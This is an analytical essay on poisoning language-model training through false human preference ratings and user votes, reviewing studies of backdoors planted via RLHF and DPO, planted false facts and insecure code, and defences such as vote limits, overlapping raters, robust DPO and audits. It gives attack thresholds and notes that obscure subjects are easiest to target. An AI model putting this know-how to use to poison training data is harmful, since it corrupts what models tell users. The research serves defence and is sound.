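Casper and colleagues had been unsure in 2023 whether a malicious rater could plant hidden behaviour in a model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that such behaviour could survive both stages of RLHF if about 5% of the ratings were false. The review by Fendley and colleagues, citing the original paper, says that falsifying this many ratings may be impractical.

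How hard it is to reach such shares depends on the number of raters. If thousands of people rate answers, an attacker would have to recruit at least a hundred of them to supply 5% of the ratings. In a team the size of InstructGPT's, two people could supply 5%, and one could supply 2.5%.

DPO has no separate reward model, so false comparisons act on the policy directly. One might expect this to make an attack easier, but theory gives some reason to think the opposite. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many comparisons an attacker would have to add to turn a model into one of the attacker's choosing. For DPO, ignoring rounding, they prove that

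false comparisons needed ≥ (λ / 0.28) × (distance − tolerance)² − honest comparisons

Here distance is how far the parameters of the attacker's target model are from those of the reference model. The tolerance reflects how close the attacker needs to get to the target, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on changing the parameters. If λ is 1, the distance is 10 and the tolerance is 1, the first part is about 290. If the developer has 100 honest comparisons, the attacker needs at least 190 false ones.

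Nika and colleagues compare this minimum with a number of false preference labels that is always enough for an attack on RLHF to succeed. DPO does better by this measure the further the attacker wants to move the model, because DPO keeps the model closer to its starting point.

With 1,000 honest comparisons in the same example, however, the minimum is negative, so the theorem guarantees no protection. The formula is uninformative in this case, though the additional honest data presumably don't make an attack easier. This is a serious gap because real collections often contain tens of thousands of comparisons, although the distances may be larger too. The proof also assumes simplified models and an attacker who knows everything about the training and can construct almost any comparison.

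Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, planted hidden harmful behaviour in several 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO. When they selected which comparisons to reverse, they needed to reverse only 0.5% of them, or about 212. They report that earlier work needed 4% or more against RLHF.

But the selection accounts for most of that difference. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of one model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average was 3.42 when 0.5% of the comparisons were selected and reversed, 2.26 when 0.5% were reversed at random, and 3.43 when 4% were reversed at random. An attacker who can't select the comparisons therefore has to reverse about as many against DPO as against RLHF. Selecting them required access to the training data and to a trained model, which an ordinary rater would not have.

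A smaller β also made the attack more effective, as expected from the formula for the ideal policy. Attacks without a hidden trigger needed far more data. For these attacks, reversing a selected 25% of the comparisons had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random. This is roughly consistent with the voting arithmetic, because an attacker who wants to make a model worse for everyone on every subject has to outvote the honest raters on every subject.

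Neither study settles which method is safer. The choice between RLHF and DPO probably matters less than who can add comparisons and whether they can also write the answers they judge.

### Users who vote on a model's own answers

A chatbot user has less control than the attackers in these experiments. The user can choose what to ask and how to vote, but the model writes the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a user could plant a false claim in the model.

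They used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on a Qwen model of similar size. Most of the training data came from a public collection of rated answers, which represented feedback from honest users. The rest simulated a user who voted for false answers and against correct ones. They trained mainly with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

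In one test, the trained models chose between a true and a false statement. In a second test, they answered freely and GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained the false content. The researchers checked a large sample of GPT-4o's judgements by hand.

| What the votes promoted | False examples | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | False claim chosen 51–65% of the time, up from 5% |
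| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | False claim chosen 81% of the time, up from 34% |
| False financial news | 100, with 10,000 honest | Two options | False claim chosen 73% of the time |
| Invented facts | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Free answers | Model kept giving its original answers |
| Invented facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Free answers | 16% false |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | Insecure version chosen 53% of the time |
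| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Free answers | 60% insecure |

A model that guesses between two options will choose the false statement half the time, so 51% and 53% show that the votes removed the model's preference for the right option but created little preference for the wrong one. Only the 65% for the invented animal and the figures for financial news are clearly above 50%. But the financial questions were ambiguous, and the model often chose the false headline before any training.

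Free-form answers are closer to what a user would see. Even when half of the 10,000 examples were false, the model repeated the invented facts in only 16% of its answers. But 200 false examples were enough to make 60% of its programs insecure. These programs did not verify a website's identity, a check that many programmers leave out for convenience.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than making it contradict what it has learned. This fits the formula for the ideal policy, which only multiplies existing probabilities. A model trained on a lot of careless code already writes some, but it almost never describes an animal that doesn't exist. Hostile votes are therefore most dangerous where a model already makes the mistake occasionally.

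The researchers also let the attacker write the answers. With the same 200 examples out of 2,000, the model repeated the false claims in 93% of its free answers. False text in a fine-tuning set can therefore do more harm than the same number of false votes, and limiting an attacker to votes protects the model a good deal, at least against invented facts.

False votes had a much weaker effect under DPO. When 200 of 2,000 examples were false, the figures for the invented animal were 11% in the two-option test and 5% in free answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51–65%. So false votes can have some effect under DPO, but how much depends heavily on the training method.

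They conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of false examples, not their share, much as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents. In the experiments with financial news, adding honest examples hardly weakened the attack, probably because no honest user had voted on the false headlines, so nothing in the data contradicted them.

This makes obscure subjects the most vulnerable. If a million honest votes favour B over A by 70% to 30%, an attacker needs 400,000 votes to cancel them out. On a subject that no honest user has asked about, a few hundred might be enough. That number can rise if the company trains on only a sample of the votes. With a random 1% sample, an attacker has to cast 20,000 votes to get about 200 into the training data.

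A chatbot that learns by imitating conversations is open to a simpler attack. Fendley and colleagues describe experiments by Weeks and colleagues (2023), who talked abusively to chatbots that were later trained on those conversations. The chatbots became abusive, to a degree the researchers could control. Such a change is obvious, whereas a slightly higher rate of insecure code could go unnoticed for a long time.

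Researchers simulated the attackers in all of these experiments, and none of the studies documents a deliberate attack through ratings on a commercial model. Tay and BlenderBot 3 show that there are many hostile users, but they are not examples of a planned campaign to change one answer. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues could not test. They say they told major AI companies about the weakness. Since companies rarely publish their users' votes, outsiders would have trouble detecting a real attack.

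### Limits on accounts and overlapping ratings

The simplest defence is to limit how many votes each account can contribute on a subject. With a limit of five, the 80 votes in the earlier example require 16 accounts. That stops someone with a single account, but not someone who can open accounts freely. The limit works better where an account costs money or requires proof of identity. It also discards honest votes from the people who use a product most.

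A developer can have several paid raters judge the same comparison. This works well against false ratings when honest raters nearly all agree. Suppose 95% of honest raters prefer B, and one of a panel of three is an attacker who always votes for A. B still wins 90% of the time, because both honest raters usually vote for it. If only 70% of honest raters prefer B, the attacker cuts B's chance of winning from 78% to 49%. A panel therefore protects ratings of clear facts much better than ratings that depend on taste or judgement, and using three raters triples the cost.

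Developers can also use overlapping ratings to detect who is lying, if they compare agreement rates within each subject. For example, a rater might judge 830 comparisons, honestly except for 80 on one subject, where they always choose A. Honest raters agree with each other 73% of the time on other subjects. On this subject, they choose B 70% of the time and A 30% of the time, so they agree with each other 58% of the time and with the attacker only 30% of the time. Over all 830 comparisons, the attacker's agreement rate is about 69%, compared with 72% for an honest rater. Chance or taste could easily explain that difference, but not the 28-point gap over the 80 comparisons on the targeted subject.

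An overall agreement rate, like the filters of Ju and colleagues, can miss an attacker who has a single target, so developers also need to audit ratings by subject. They could look for sudden increases in the number of ratings on a subject or changes in the majority. In the example, 80 new votes are a tiny share of 100,000 comparisons, but they increase the number on that subject by 40%.

### Separating the people who ask from the people who judge

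In the HH-RLHF collection, the same person wrote each prompt and chose between the answers. Rando and Tramèr suggest dividing these jobs between two people, which would keep a single attacker from controlling both the subject of a prompt and the choice of answer.

User feedback doesn't separate the people who ask questions from the people who judge answers, since users vote on answers to their own questions. A company can partly restore this separation by using a vote to flag an answer, then asking someone else to judge the answer before training on it. That costs money, and the second person may not know what the user wanted, as happened when crowdworkers checked BlenderBot 3's votes.

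Baumgärtner and colleagues instead propose taking the ratings for the reward model and the examples for SFT from different sources. They used a reward model trained only on honest ratings to choose among the slanted model's answers. It rarely chose slanted ones until most of the available answers were slanted. They didn't train a model on those choices, so the benefit over a full training run is uncertain.

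Honest ratings can also undo damage from other sources. Fendley and colleagues report that RLHF greatly weakened one attack that researchers had planted in crowdsourced instructions. But they also report experiments in which common defences could not remove harmful behaviour that code-writing models had already learned, so developers can't rely on a later stage of training to undo damage from an earlier one.

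### Robust training and voting rules

Another approach accepts that some ratings are false and changes how the model learns from them. Several methods correct for random mistakes. If raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, a true preference of 70% shows up as 66%, and a developer who knows the error rate can work backwards:

true share = (observed share − error rate) / (1 − 2 × error rate)

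This gives (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8, or 70%. For the subject on which 80 false votes have produced a tie, the observed share is 50%, and the correction leaves it unchanged, since (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8 is also 50%. The correction assumes that errors fall equally on both sides, but an attacker's votes all fall on one.

Results from Fu and colleagues fit this reasoning. They compared five training methods on attacks meant to make a model less helpful or less harmless. The average drop was 30.0 points for ordinary DPO and 28.6 for rDPO, a version designed for noisy ratings. IPO was the most resistant, but its average drop was still 22.7 points. It was not designed as a defence, and the researchers think it did better partly because it fits the training comparisons less closely.

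Work on deliberate attacks is more recent. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that earlier defences for training on stored comparisons dealt with random noise or changes in the kind of data. It proposes versions of DPO that allow for a limited number of deliberately reversed comparisons. Attack methods are improving too, but *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that attacking ratings is harder than attacking numerical rewards, because a false comparison affects the finished model less directly and less predictably.

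Any defence that allows for deliberate reversals has to ignore some real but narrow majorities, and the more attackers it guards against, the more of these it has to ignore. Suppose 140 votes favour B and 60 favour A, and all of them look honest. If the developer assumes that attackers may have reversed up to 30 votes, the true count for B is at least 110, so B still wins. If the limit is 50, the true count could be as low as 90, and the developer can't safely train on the preference.

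Strategy-proof voting rules address a different problem. Under such a rule, nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. The Borda count is not strategy-proof, as the earlier example with three answers showed. For marks on a scale, taking the median instead of the average removes the reward for exaggeration. If five raters give an answer 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8, the average and the median are both 7. If one of the raters who gave 6 changes it to 0, the average falls to 5.8 but the median stays at 7.

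The median still moves if enough attackers vote together. A simple majority vote between two answers is strategy-proof, since the best way to support an answer is to vote for it, but an attacker who wants a model to give answer A can vote for A 80 times. No rule for counting votes can show whether those 80 votes came from 80 people, or whether A is true.

### Looking for false ratings by hand or by program

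A program that searches for unusual data may miss false comparisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried detection methods developed for images, where a network's internal representations of poisoned examples often differ from those of the other examples. In their language models, the representations of false comparisons weren't distinct, even when those comparisons made up 5% of the data. In experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the planted answers were also very similar to the honest ones in wording and meaning.

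Human reviewers can check whether an answer is true, which these programs don't attempt. But a random check is unlikely to help. A sample of 1,000 from about 100,000 comparisons would contain on average 0.8 of the 80 false votes. The reviewer also might not recognise a false vote in the sample, because 30% of honest raters also prefer A. If the developer already suspects the subject, a sample of 100 from the 280 comparisons on that subject would include about 29 of the false votes, and a pattern might appear.

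Reviewers also need the right knowledge. Any reviewer can reject a made-up animal after checking an encyclopedia, but the insecure programs did what the user asked, so a reviewer who only ran them would have approved them.

A developer can test the finished model without having to find the false votes, but general tests are too broad. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, scores on a short version of MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, hardly changed even when the model had learned to prefer false claims. A developer could instead ask the model the same large set of questions before and after each update, and have people examine the subjects where its answers changed most. For code, the developer could run a security scanner on programs written by both versions. These comparisons would catch the effects of raters' honest mistakes as well as deliberately false ratings, but only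 on subjects that the questions cover.
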